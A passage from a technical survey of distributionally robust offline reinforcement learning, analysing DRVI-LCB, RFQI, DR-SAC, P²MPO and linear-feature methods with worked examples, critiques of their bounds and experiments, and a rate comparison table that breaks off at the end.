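Shi and Chi tested DRVI-LCB on the betting game introduced earlier, in which a gambler tries to reach a balance of 50 within 100 bets on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. At σ = 0.1, they compared it with DRVI, which uses the same robust value iteration without the penalty, and repeated each run 10 times.

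With 100 independent records for every pair at every step, DRVI-LCB's policy was closer to the best robust value than DRVI's from every starting balance. Both methods improved as the number of records rose from 100 to 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and DRVI-LCB needed fewer records than DRVI to reach a given accuracy.

These logs are large for such a small game. With 676 pairs and 100 steps, 100 records for each pair at each step come to 6.8 million transitions, and 5,000 records come to 338 million. The only unknown is the coin's chance of heads, but both methods estimate it separately at each pair and step. The theorem's formula gives a far larger requirement, about 10¹⁷ transitions with ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1. The formula is useful for comparing how data requirements scale, but it hardly helps in deciding how long to run a simulator.

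The experiments also cannot have used c = 1. With c = 1 and a 5% failure probability, the penalty for any bet above zero would be at or near its cap of 100, even with 5,000 records, so the estimates would all be about zero. The advantage of DRVI-LCB in these tests is therefore evidence for a penalty with a much smaller constant than the theory suggests.

In another test, Shi and Chi generated whole episodes with a policy that bets at random. DRVI-LCB again did better than DRVI, especially when there were few episodes. These episodes are closer to a real log, but a random policy still tries every action eventually. Neither test used data from a behaviour policy that systematically avoided some actions, the case where the theory of partial coverage matters most.

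They also varied the number of states from 25 to 250, with 300 records each. DRVI-LCB stayed ahead, and the loss in robust value grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. This does not test the factor S in the theorem, because with a fixed number of records per pair, the log grows with the table and the theorem's error bound stays about the same.

#### Where the ordinary policy loses

The last experiment tested robustness. Shi and Chi trained DRVI-LCB on 1,000 records per pair and step, with radii of 0.01 and 0.2, and compared the policies with the optimal policy for a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. They then changed the chance of heads to values between 0.25 and 0.75 and counted wins over 3,000 episodes.

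When the chance of heads was near 0.6, the ordinary policy won most often. Once the chance fell below about 0.5, it did much worse than the robust policies. The policy with a radius of 0.2 differed more from the ordinary policy than the one with a radius of 0.01 did.

A simple comparison shows why the change comes near 0.5. A gambler with a balance of 25 could stake 5 each time or stake everything at once:

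| Chance of heads | Wins when staking 5 each time | Wins when staking all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.29 | 1% | 29% |

The calculation ignores the limit of 100 bets, which rarely matters at these stakes. Many small bets let the gambler's advantage add up when the coin is favourable. If it is unfavourable, the gambler should make few, large bets, because each extra bet helps the house.

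A KL radius of 0.01 lowers the worst-case chance of heads only to 0.53, where small stakes are still best. A radius of 0.2 lowers it to 0.29, so the robust policy bets boldly, which does much worse than small stakes if the real coin matches the simulator's.

The game also suits rectangular sets unusually well. A lower chance of heads hurts the gambler at every balance, so the opponent always picks the same worst coin. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the method performs when rectangularity makes the worst case unrealistic, as with the ramp and the crate.

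### Other distances and long-run averages

Shi and Chi list total variation and chi-square uncertainty sets as open directions for learning from a fixed log. If the log contains every state-action pair, results for queryable simulators also apply. When such a result requires n records per pair, a log of independent transitions needs about n/d_min records in total, where d_min is the frequency of the rarest pair. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* finds that total variation sets can make learning easier than in the ordinary problem, while chi-square sets never do.

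For total variation sets, requiring the data to cover every state-action pair loses little, because partial coverage would still have to include every state and could leave out only some actions. With chi-square sets, as with KL sets, the data can also leave out any state that π* cannot reach in the simulator, so a theorem for partial coverage would be more useful.

*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves a bound for chi-square sets with a fixed log and partial coverage. The bound applies to problems whose transition probabilities have a linear structure, not to general tables. It suggests that learning becomes harder at large radii, consistent with the tabular results for queryable simulators.

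Another extension replaces the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an unlimited run, which suits a robot that patrols indefinitely. A fixed log is more limiting here because the policy may drift into poorly covered states at any time. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) studies this problem without an uncertainty set. It notes that earlier guarantees needed the log to cover only one target policy but still depended on a complexity measure taken over all policies, which can make the bounds vacuous.

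*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds the uncertainty set and proves a lower bound of the order of

S A (H_σ + σ H_σ²) / ε²

where H_σ limits the span of the best robust policy's relative values, which is roughly how much more total reward the policy can expect from the best starting state than from the worst. For H_σ = 100, a radius of 0.1 makes the bound 11 times as large as a radius of zero. This result applies to a class of problems whose radii may be anything up to σ. The paper contrasts it with a discounted lower bound in which every radius equals σ and robustness can reduce the data needed. Its bound depends on the number of pairs and contains no coverage coefficient, so it does not show how the requirement changes when the log covers some pairs better than others.

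## Learning a policy with fitted value functions

DRVI-LCB keeps one table entry per state-action pair, so it cannot handle a robot whose state is a list of joint angles and speeds. Hardly any two records in such a robot's log share the same state. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI), a standard method for ordinary offline learning, replaces the table with a function, often a neural network, that gives similar states similar values. In each round, FQI computes a target for every record by adding the reward to the discounted value of the recorded next state. It then fits a new Q function to the targets by least squares.

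Panaganti and colleagues adapt FQI to total variation sets in an algorithm called Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI). To their knowledge, it was the first method with a performance guarantee for robust learning from a fixed log in arbitrarily large state spaces.

### One learned function instead of many searches

The dual form for total variation needs a number η at every state-action pair, and the best η changes whenever Q does. A table with 676 pairs needs 676 searches per round. With continuous states there are infinitely many pairs, and searching only at the logged pairs is still slow. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared training times on a simulated pendulum with a KL set, whose dual also has one number to find per pair. Training took 260 minutes for 8,000 steps with separate searches, and 4.7 minutes for 10,000 steps with a single learned function instead.

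Separate searches would also give wrong answers. If a pair has only one record, and the next state in it has value v, the worst-case estimate is (1 − ρ)v. This is too high on average, as in the earlier example with values of 0, 5 and 10. The learner has to pool records from similar pairs to find out how much the next-state values vary.

RFQI therefore learns a function g(s,a) that supplies η at any pair. Write vᵢ for the value of the next state in record i, which is the largest Q(s′ᵢ,b) over the actions b. If the lowest value of any state is 0, RFQI chooses g to minimise

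L(g) = (1/N) Σ [ (g(sᵢ,aᵢ) − vᵢ)₊ − (1 − ρ) g(sᵢ,aᵢ) ]

Each term is the dual objective with its sign reversed. If g can take any value at each pair, minimising the average is the same as minimising each term separately, because the value of g at one pair does not affect the other terms. In practice g comes from a limited class of functions, such as small neural networks, which makes it share information between similar pairs.

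This loss is also used in quantile regression. Raising g slightly at a pair changes the expected loss in proportion to P(v < g) − (1 − ρ), so the best g is the value that v falls below with probability 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.2 this is the 80th percentile, which fits the opponent's strategy of taking probability from the best 20% of outcomes.

### One round of RFQI

RFQI starts from Q = 0 and repeats two steps:

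1. Fit g by minimising L(g), with the vᵢ computed from the current Q.
2. Compute a target yᵢ for each record, and fit the new Q by minimising Σ (yᵢ − Q(sᵢ,aᵢ))².

The targets are

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ [ (1 − ρ) g(sᵢ,aᵢ) − (g(sᵢ,aᵢ) − vᵢ)₊ ]

After K rounds, the learned policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

Suppose many records share one pair, with a reward of 1, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2 and the next-state values from that example. The 80th percentile of these values is 10, so the best g is 10. The table shows the targets for this g, two worse choices of g, and ordinary FQI.

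| Next-state value | Frequency | FQI | RFQI, g = 10 | RFQI, g = 5 | RFQI, g = each record's own v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 10 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Average | | 7.75 | 5.95 | 4.15 | 6.4 |

Least squares fits the average of the targets, so with g = 10 the new Q value is 5.95, which is the reward plus the discounted worst case (1 + 0.9 × 5.5). The target of −0.8 is below any possible value, but this does no harm because it affects the fit only through the average.

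Once g is fixed, the targets are linear in the nominal distribution, so a single next state per record gives an unbiased target for that g. A poor g that does not depend on the individual records, such as g = 5, can only make the average too low. The average becomes too high if the network for g is flexible enough to memorise each record's next-state value. In that case, shown in the last column, the average rises to 6.4 and RFQI becomes ordinary FQI with a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ), here 0.72.

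### The theorem, term by term

Let F be the set of functions available for Q and G the set available for g, both finite. Panaganti and colleagues prove that after K rounds on N independent records, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the robust value of the learned policy is below the best robust value by at most

γᴷ/(1−γ)²  +  √C (√(6ε_c) + γ ε_dual)/(1−γ)²  +  (16/(ρ(1−γ)³)) √(18 C log(2|F||G|/δ)/N)

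Here √C is the limit on occupancy ratios in their coverage condition. The numbers ε_c and ε_dual measure how poorly F and G fit the functions they have to represent. (The steps of the proof lead to somewhat larger constants than the theorem states, but the terms scale in the same way.)

The first term is the error from stopping after K rounds. At γ = 0.9 it is 100 × 0.9ᴷ, which falls below 0.1 after 66 rounds.

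The second term is the approximation error, and neither more data nor more rounds reduce it. Suppose C is 100 and the best fit in F has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 relative to the correct update, so ε_c is 0.0001. At γ = 0.9, this error alone contributes about 24 to the bound, although no policy's return can exceed 10. The bound assumes that errors from every round add up in the worst possible way.

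The last term is the statistical error. With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2, C = 100 and a logarithm of 100, a million records give a bound of about 34,000, and reducing it to 1 takes about 10¹⁵ records. A logarithm of 100 is also optimistic, since log|F| is about 2.2 million for a neural network with 100,000 weights stored as 32-bit numbers. Like the bound for DRVI-LCB, this one is little help in deciding how many records to collect.

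Solving for N gives a requirement proportional to C log(|F||G|/δ) / (ρ²(1−γ)⁶ε²) for a loss of ε. Panaganti and colleagues report a requirement that grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon instead of the sixth, but for a loss of ε/(1−γ).

The factor 1/ρ² comes from the range they allow for g, which extends up to 2/(ρ(1−γ)), and not from robustness, as they claim. The best g is a percentile of the next-state values, so it never exceeds 1/(1−γ). Capping g at that value keeps the best g in the range and removes the factor from the proof. The bound then no longer grows without limit as the radius ρ shrinks and the problem approaches ordinary offline learning.

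### Where the assumptions fail

The coverage condition has to hold for every policy because RFQI has no pessimistic penalty. Suppose the log contains only one action in some state, worth 5, and the network extrapolates a value of 10 for another action. A record that leads to this state for certain, with a reward of 1, should have a target of 1 + 0.72 × 5 = 4.6. RFQI takes the maximum over both actions, so its target is 1 + 0.72 × 10 = 8.2. Guarding against changes in the environment does not help, because the opponent scales down the correct value and the extrapolated value by the same factor.

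Completeness means that for every function Q in F, the robust update TQ is also in F, or close to it. It is not enough for F to contain the right answer. One standard type of counterexample has two states that both lead to the second state, no rewards, and an F that contains only functions with value w in the first state and 2w in the second. The right answer, w = 0, is in F. But if the two states are equally common in the log, each round of fitting multiplies w by 1.2γ(1 − ρ). With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05, this factor is 1.026, so any small positive error grows each round until it reaches the limit on Q. With ρ = 0.2, the factor is 0.86, and the error shrinks toward zero.

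The proof requires F to contain good fits to the updates that RFQI computes with its learned g, but this assumption covers only updates with the best possible g. Assuming completeness for every g in G would close the gap. A rough calculation suggests that the original assumption is enough, but with an error that shrinks like N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/2).

Dual realizability is the assumption that G contains a nearly optimal g for every Q in F. When it fails, the targets are too low, by amounts that differ between actions. Suppose ρ = 0.2, G contains only constant functions, and the fit gives g = 10. For a safe action whose next state always has value 5, the worst case is 4, but the formula gives 3. For a risky action whose next state has value 10 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise, the formula gives 3.5, which is correct. The learner then prefers the risky action, although the safe one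 has the better worst case.

The fail-state removes the minimum over all states from the dual form. That minimum would be hard to compute with a neural network because the learner would have to search the whole state space for the network's lowest output. If a task has no fail-state but all its rewards are positive, using 0 for the minimum still gives a lower bound, but the policy then guards against a failure that cannot happen.

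Negative rewards cause a worse problem. If the next state always has value −100 and ρ = 0.2, the formula with a minimum of 0 gives −80, so the supposed worst case is better than the ordinary value. If g cannot be negative, as in the theorem, the formula gives −100, which includes no robustness. Adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative avoids both problems, as long as episodes do not end early.

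### Tests on simulated robots

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on three standard simulators: CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Half-Cheetah, a running robot with two legs. They trained on a log from the unmodified simulator and then changed its settings. They report averages over 20 seeded runs. (The captions in their appendix refer to 20 episodes, so the averages may not come from 20 separate trainings.)

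The CartPole experiments varied the force of each push and the length of the pole, and replaced some of the policy's actions with random ones. They compared RFQI with FQI, DQN and "soft-robust" DQN. DQN is a common method that learns by interacting with the simulator, and its soft-robust variant trains on several versions of the simulator. When 40% of actions were random, RFQI's reward was 75% higher than FQI's. RFQI did about as well as soft-robust DQN, although RFQI used data from only one version of the simulator.

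For Hopper, the main comparison was with FQI and with TD3, another method that learns by interaction. TD3 did well near the original settings, but its reward fell faster than RFQI's as the settings changed more. The table gives examples for Hopper and Half-Cheetah. The benchmark logs come from a public collection and record a partly trained policy.

| Simulator and log | Change | FQI reward | RFQI reward |
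|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, own log | Foot joint stiffness of 15 instead of 0 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, benchmark log | Joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, benchmark log | One setting changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

RFQI did no better than FQI on the benchmark logs when Hopper's actuator range or thigh stiffness changed, or when Half-Cheetah's joint damping or friction changed. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the logs were not representative of these settings.

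The RFQI paper tests radii from 0.2 to 0.6 and finds 0.5 best for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 best for Half-Cheetah, but it does not say which scores this was based on. If the scores came from the modified simulators, the results show what RFQI can do with a well-chosen radius, but engineers who have only the log cannot choose it that way.

#### What a radius of 0.5 does in a deterministic simulator

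In their standard versions, all three simulators are deterministic, so the state and action determine the next state. The exact worst case over a total variation set with a fail-state is then (1 − ρ) times the next state's value, which makes the robust policy the ordinary optimal policy for a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ). With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, that factor is 0.495, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 2.

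In other words, the policy prepares for an opponent who can permanently knock the robot over on half of all steps, which is very different from a stiffer joint. The gains may still be real, since a policy that relies less on distant predictions can be less sensitive to errors in them. An obvious comparison would be FQI with a discount factor of 0.495 instead of the 0.99 used in the FQI runs. If it matched RFQI, engineers with a deterministic simulator could omit g.

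#### The program behind the results

The theorem does not cover the program that produced these results. The theorem assumes that RFQI minimizes each loss exactly and chooses from all actions. The program builds on Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), an offline method that trains a generative network to propose actions similar to the logged ones, adjusts them slightly, and chooses only from those. The program also keeps two Q networks and computes each next-state value as 0.75 times the lower estimate plus 0.25 times the higher one.

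Both changes protect against overestimating the values of actions missing from the log. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming full coverage. The FQI baseline has the same protections, so they do not explain RFQI's advantage over it.

### DR-SAC: a KL set and a learned simulator

Distributionally robust soft actor-critic (DR-SAC), published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, uses a KL set. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions. SAC also encourages randomness by adding the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, multiplied by a weight α, to the reward.

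As in RFQI, a learned function g(s,a) supplies the dual variable, here the λ of the KL dual. But the KL dual contains the logarithm of an expectation, and an estimate of it from a single next state includes no robustness, as the coin example showed.

Cui and colleagues solve this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative network that they train on the log. Given a state, an action and some random numbers, it outputs a possible next state, and different random numbers give different outputs. DR-SAC draws several next states for each logged pair and averages over them to estimate the expectation. It then takes a few gradient steps on g and updates the Q and policy networks.

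#### What the proofs cover

Cui and colleagues prove that an idealised version of DR-SAC converges to the best robust policy, with the entropy bonus counted as part of the reward. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, a known nominal model and exact updates. The experiments instead used continuous actions, a VAE as the model and gradient steps on neural networks.

They also bound the loss caused by an error in the fitted model. This bound contains a factor of at least exp(2V_max), where V_max is the highest possible value. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is at least 100, so the factor is at least 10⁸⁶. The bound also requires the fitted model to allow exactly the same next states as the simulator. This condition fails if the simulator is deterministic and the VAE's outputs vary at all.

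So neither RFQI nor DR-SAC has a proof for the version that its experiments tested.

#### Results and training times

Cui and colleagues trained agents on logs of a million transitions from five simulators and averaged rewards over 50 episodes. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft, DR-SAC earned 240 when the engine power changed by 20%, while every other method earned less than 180. When the power dropped by 30%, DR-SAC earned 9.8 times as much as SAC, the figure highlighted in the paper's abstract. That ratio is not very informative, because LunarLander's rewards can be negative and the ratio becomes very large when SAC's reward is near zero.

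The gains were smaller in other environments. On Pendulum, DR-SAC outperformed SAC by 35% when the pendulum's length changed by 20%. On Half-Cheetah, DR-SAC's reward stayed above 6,300 as the damping of the back joints varied by up to 50%, while SAC's dropped below 5,950.

DR-SAC trained faster than RFQI, taking 4 minutes instead of 93 on CartPole, 36 instead of 238 on LunarLander and 32 instead of 159 on Reacher, a simulated arm. Most of the difference comes from fitting g, because RFQI took 1,000 gradient steps on g per update and DR-SAC took 5. When Cui and colleagues reduced the number of steps for RFQI, its reward fell even in the unmodified simulator.

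Their comparison of robustness is less informative because they set RFQI's total variation radius to the same number as DR-SAC's KL radius, though the two scales are not comparable. The number was 0.75 on CartPole, 0.25 on LunarLander and 0.2 on Reacher. A total variation radius of 0.75 lets the opponent end the run on three quarters of all steps, and is outside the range that Panaganti and colleagues searched.

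RFQI and FQI both did poorly on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah even when the simulator was unchanged, although RFQI had scored about 5,500 on Half-Cheetah in the earlier tests. Cui and colleagues suggest that the cause was their logs, which contained 30% to 50% random actions. BCQ imitates the logged actions, including the random ones. On Pendulum, negative rewards may also have contributed to RFQI's failure, but they cannot explain FQI's.

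SAC, by contrast, does not restrict itself to logged actions, so it needs a log that covers a wide range of actions, as these logs did. DR-SAC takes the lowest of several Q estimates, which gives some protection against poor coverage, but none of these tests used a log from a policy that rarely departs from its preferred action.

#### Where the robustness comes from

The standard versions of Pendulum, Reacher and Half-Cheetah are deterministic. KL sets allow no next states beyond those the simulator can already produce, so an exact KL-robust method would learn the same policy as SAC on these tasks. DR-SAC's gains on them must come from how it approximates the problem, most likely from variation in the VAE's outputs.

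If the values of the generated next states are roughly normally distributed, the KL worst case is their mean minus √(2σ) standard deviations. At σ = 0.5, the radius that worked best on Pendulum, DR-SAC then subtracts one standard deviation. This caution is sensible because it lowers the estimate for actions whose value would change a lot if the next state were slightly different. But the amount subtracted depends on how much the VAE's outputs happen to vary, so σ no longer measures a distance from the simulator.

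The choice of generative model mattered in the tests on Pendulum. A diffusion model gave robustness similar to the VAE's but took at least 4.5 times as long to train, and normalising flows, another kind of generative network, were unstable even in the unmodified simulator. Changing the VAE's number of random inputs between 5 and 20 made little difference.

### Other divergences without a generative model

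Cui and colleagues argue that a KL set makes a generative model necessary. This is true of the dual form they use, but Panaganti and colleagues start from a more general one with two numbers per pair. For a KL set it becomes

max over λ > 0 and η of { η − λσ − λ E_q[exp((η − V)/λ − 1)] }

Choosing the best η for a given λ recovers the earlier formula with the logarithm. If we leave η free instead, the expression is linear in q, so one next state per record gives an unbiased target, as with total variation.

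For the coin that leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, with σ = 0.1, the best λ is about 11.1 and the best η about 16.0. Each record of heads then contributes 7.9 and each record of tails −2.4. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 3.78, the correct worst case. A KL version of RFQI could therefore learn two functions, λ(s,a) and η(s,a), from the log alone. In the penalised formulation, where λ is fixed in advance, it would need to learn only η. The same approach works for chi-square sets, with a squared term in place of the exponential.

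RFQI's theorem covers only total variation. A proof for KL would have to keep λ away from zero, because otherwise the exponential can become arbitrarily large and a few records could dominate the regression. It would also have to limit how flexible the two functions are, because if they can memorise individual records, each target reduces to the ordinary FQI target and robustness is lost.

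## Learning a policy from an estimated model or linear features

RFQI has a guarantee for large state spaces, but only if the log covers every policy. DRVI-LCB needs the log to cover only the best robust policy, but its penalty requires a visit count for each state-action pair. Blanchet and colleagues handle large state spaces under partial coverage with Doubly Pessimistic Model-based Policy Optimization (P²MPO), which fits a model of the simulator, then guards separately against errors in the fit and changes in the environment.

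### One worst case inside another

P²MPO starts from K logged episodes and a class of candidate models:

1. For each step of the episode, find the model P̂ in the class that gives the logged next states the highest likelihood.
2. Keep every model P in the class that satisfies (1/K) Σ ‖P̂(· | s,a) − P(· | s,a)‖₁² ≤ ξ, where the sum runs over the logged pairs and the norm is twice the total variation distance. These models form the confidence region.
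3. Score each policy π by Ĵ(π) = min over P in the region of [ min over P′ in U(P) of V(π, P′) ], where U(P) is the uncertainty set around P.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The limit ξ shrinks like 1/K, so the confidence region narrows around the simulator as the logged data grows, while the radius of U(P) stays fixed. The outer minimum therefore accounts for sampling error, and the inner minimum accounts for the difference between the simulator and reality.

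The coin from earlier sections shows why the learner needs both. Its value is 0.6 in the simulator and 0.38 in the worst case at a KL radius of 0.1. Suppose ξ is 3.2 divided by the number of records, and the alternative to the coin is a guaranteed 0.5.

| Records of the coin | Uncertainty set only | Confidence region only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all heads | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 500, of which 300 heads | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
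| Unlimited | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

With five records, the learner picks the coin if it uses only the uncertainty set or only the confidence region. The KL ball around "always heads" contains no other distribution, so the uncertainty set alone does not help. The confidence region covers only what the simulator might be, and more data cannot correct that. With both, the learner correctly takes the sure 0.5.

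The confidence region also replaces the visit-count penalty. It limits the average error over the log, so the fit at a rarely logged pair can be far off without raising the average much. If ξ is 0.001, the error in total variation distance can be up to 0.05 for a pair that makes up 10% of the log and up to 0.5 for one that makes up 0.1%. For a pair that never appears, only the model class limits the error. Blanchet and colleagues contrast this with Shi and Chi's penalty, which depends on a tabular setting and on the particular form of the uncertainty set.

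### The general bound

Suppose the confidence region contains P°. Then Ĵ never exceeds the true robust value R of any policy, because P° is one of the models in the outer minimum. P²MPO's policy π̂ has the highest score, so

R(π*) − R(π̂) ≤ R(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ≤ R(π*) − Ĵ(π*)

The last expression concerns only π*, the best robust policy. Errors in the scores of other policies don't matter, so the log can omit actions that only bad policies take.

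The remaining difference is a sum of one-step errors. At each step, the error is the change in the worst-case expectation when a model from the region replaces P° at the centre of the uncertainty set. These errors count in proportion to how often π* visits each pair under some model in U, but the log measures them in its own proportions. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts one weighting into the other at a cost of √C_sq, where C_sq is the average coverage coefficient defined earlier. The result is

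R(π*) − R(π̂) ≤ √C_sq · Σ_h √Err_h

where Err_h is the largest mean squared one-step error at step h, averaged over the log, for any model in the region.

For a total variation set, the one-step error is easy to control. With η fixed, the dual form is an ordinary expectation of values between 0 and H. Replacing one nominal model with another changes it by at most H times the distance between them. Leaving out constants, the bound becomes

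√C_sq · H² · √(L/K)

where L is roughly the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the whole class closely. The radius does not appear, but it still matters through C_sq, which grows quickly with the radius for total variation sets.

### The exponential factor under KL

For a KL set of radius σ, the bound is larger by a factor of exp(H/λ_min)/σ, where λ_min is a positive lower bound that Blanchet and colleagues assume for the optimal dual variable λ. As in the early tabular results, the exponential comes from dividing by Z = E_q[exp(−V/λ)], which can be as small as exp(−H/λ). The factor 1/σ arises for the same reason as in DRVI-LCB's penalty.

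The size of the exponential depends on the radius σ. For the coin with values of 10 and 0 and a horizon of 10, the best λ is 11.1 at σ = 0.1, 4.2 at σ = 0.5 and 1.5 at σ = 0.9, so the exponential is about 2.5, 11 and 690, respectively. The data requirement grows with the square of the exponential. At σ = 0.92, the best λ reaches zero and the bound is infinite. The bound is also infinite at any radius if the simulator has a state-action pair whose next state is certain, because the best λ for that pair is zero.

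Shi and Chi's tabular bound replaces the exponential with the smallest transition probability and the smallest logged frequency, but both can be zero when there are infinitely many states. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether a KL bound for large state spaces can avoid depending on all three quantities.

### What structure in the model saves

For a table with no further structure, L is on the order of S²A, so a total variation set needs about C_sq S²A H⁴/ε² episodes. A method designed for tables should need fewer, and this number is impractically large when the state has many components.

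Factored models reduce L. Suppose a state has d components, each with m possible values, and that the next value of component i depends on the action and on only k_i components of the current state. P²MPO then fits each component separately, and Blanchet and colleagues replace S²A in the bound with

d · A · Σ_i m^(1+k_i)

If a state has 10 components with four possible values each, there are about a million states. With four actions, S²A is 4.4 × 10¹². If only two components are relevant to each component's next value, the factored expression is 25,600.

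This saving applies to fitting the model and not to coverage, because C_sq still compares frequencies of whole states. If the components evolve independently, C_sq is the product of the components' coefficients. If each coefficient is 1.5, C_sq is about 58 with 10 components and about 190,000 with 30.

For continuous states, Blanchet and colleagues analyse two other classes. In a kernel model, the transition density is a weighted sum of fixed smooth functions of (s, a, s′), with a limit on the size of the weights. If the importance of the j-th function decays like exp(−jᵗ), with t below 1/2, then L grows only like (log K)^(1 + 1/t). Researchers usually omit such factors when they state the rate, but this one can be large. With t = 1/4 and log K = 20, it is 20⁵, or 3.2 million. The neural model is a very wide two-layer network whose weights stay close to their starting values, so it behaves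 almost like a kernel model.

### Whether anyone can run P²MPO

Blanchet and colleagues give no procedure for computing the double minimum and report no experiments. The inner minimum is the usual robust evaluation. The outer minimum is the difficult one because the confidence region limits the average error over all logged pairs. A larger error at one pair leaves less room for error at the others, so the region is not rectangular and the one-step recursion does not apply.

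Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* that an earlier method by Uehara and Sun also has no tractable implementation. That method is for ordinary offline learning and takes a worst case over models close to the fitted one. P²MPO is best read as a proof that partial coverage can be enough in large state spaces.

When the table is small, a workable substitute is to give each state-action pair its own margin e(s,a) for estimation error instead of one average limit. For total variation sets, the balls of radius ρ around all distributions within e of q̂ together form a single ball of radius ρ + e around q̂, so the double minimum becomes one ordinary robust update with a larger radius. If the toy robot falls on 5% of the fast steps in its log, with e = 0.05 and ρ = 0.10, the opponent can raise the fall rate to 20%. The value of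 always moving fast is then 3.57, compared with 4.26 without the margin. The drawback is extra caution, because the opponent may use the full margin at every pair at once.

### Linear features with an uncertainty set for each

Linear models with rectangularity by feature give practical algorithms with provable guarantees. As before, the transition probabilities mix d factors μᵢ with known weights φᵢ(s,a), and each factor has its own uncertainty set. The reward is now linear in the same weights, with coefficients θᵢ. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used KL sets of this kind to obtain what they describe as the first finite-sample bounds for robust offline learning with linear features.

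Because no weight is negative, the opponent does the most harm by making every factor as bad as possible. If wᵢ is the worst-case expected value of the next state under factor i, the robust update is

(TQ)(s,a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) (θᵢ + wᵢ)

The updated Q function is again linear in the features. RFQI has to assume this property, completeness, but here it follows from the set-up.

Earlier robust methods with linear features computed a worst case for each state-action pair and then fitted a linear function to the results. Ma and colleagues use a one-step problem with actions from 0 to 1 to show how this can go wrong. The reward for action 0 is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward for action 1 is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Rewards for actions in between come from a mixture of the two distributions. With a separate uncertainty set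 for each action, the worst case is a curve, because the opponent can also change the proportions of a mixture. A straight line fitted to that curve ranked action 1 above action 0, although action 0 had the better worst case. With an uncertainty set for each factor, the worst case is a straight line and the actions are ranked correctly.

The gain depends on the weights φ also being right in the real environment. Suppose one factor always leads to a state worth 10, another always leads to a state worth 0, and an action mixes them with weights 0.6 and 0.4. A KL set of radius 0.1 around the action's next-state distribution lowers its value from 6 to 3.8. KL sets around the factors leave the value at 6, because each factor has only one outcome. They therefore exclude a real environment in which the bad factor has more weight. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*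 (2025) addresses this case by placing the uncertainty set around the mixture's weights.

#### The regression step

No record comes from a single factor, so the learner has to separate the factors by regression. For a total variation set, it caps the next-state values at η and regresses them on the features. The expected capped value at a pair is Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) E_μᵢ[min(V, η)], so the regression coefficients estimate the factors' capped means. The worst case for factor i is then

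wᵢ = max over η of { coefficientᵢ(η) − ρ(η − V_min) }

For example, suppose the capped value averages 8.6 for pairs with weights (0.9, 0.1) and 7 for pairs with weights (0.5, 0.5). The fitted coefficients are then 9 and 5. If V_min is 0, ρ is 0.1 and the best η for both factors is 10, the factors' worst-case values are 8 and 4. A pair with weights (0.2, 0.8) then has a worst-case next-state value of 4.8, even if the log does not contain that pair. With a KL set, the learner regresses exp(−V/λ) instead of the capped value and searches over λ.

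#### A penalty for each feature

Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, add a pessimistic penalty to the total variation version and call the algorithm DROP. Up to a constant and logarithms, the penalty is

b(s,a) = √d · H · Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) √( (Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ ),  with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ

where the sum in Λ runs over the logged pairs at that step. In a table, every pair is its own feature, Λ is diagonal with the visit counts plus 1 as its entries, and the penalty again shrinks like one over the square root of the count.

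In ordinary offline learning with linear features, the standard penalty uses √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) in place of the sum over i. The two can differ greatly. If all 1,000 records have weights (0.5, 0.5), then for a pair with those weights the ordinary expression is 0.03, because the log contains that pair 1,000 times, while the robust expression is 0.71. If half the records instead have weights (0.9, 0.1) and half have (0.1, 0.9), the robust expression for the same pair falls to 0.05.

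The larger penalty reflects a real lack of information. Suppose the next state after a pair with weights (0.5, 0.5) is worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. This could be because each factor leads to either state with equal probability, or because one factor always leads to 10 and the other always to 0. The ordinary expected value is 5 in both cases, but with a KL radius of 0.1 for each factor, the worst-case value is 2.8 in the first and 5 in the second. No number of records with these weights can distinguish the two cases. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that function approximation is probably harder in the robust problem than in the ordinary one, and this example shows one way it is harder.

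#### Comparing the rates

The table converts the published error bounds into numbers of episodes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The entries for Ma and colleagues show only the dependence on d and ε.

| Method | Set | What the log must cover | Sufficient number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, without penalty | KL | Every feature direction | d/ε² |
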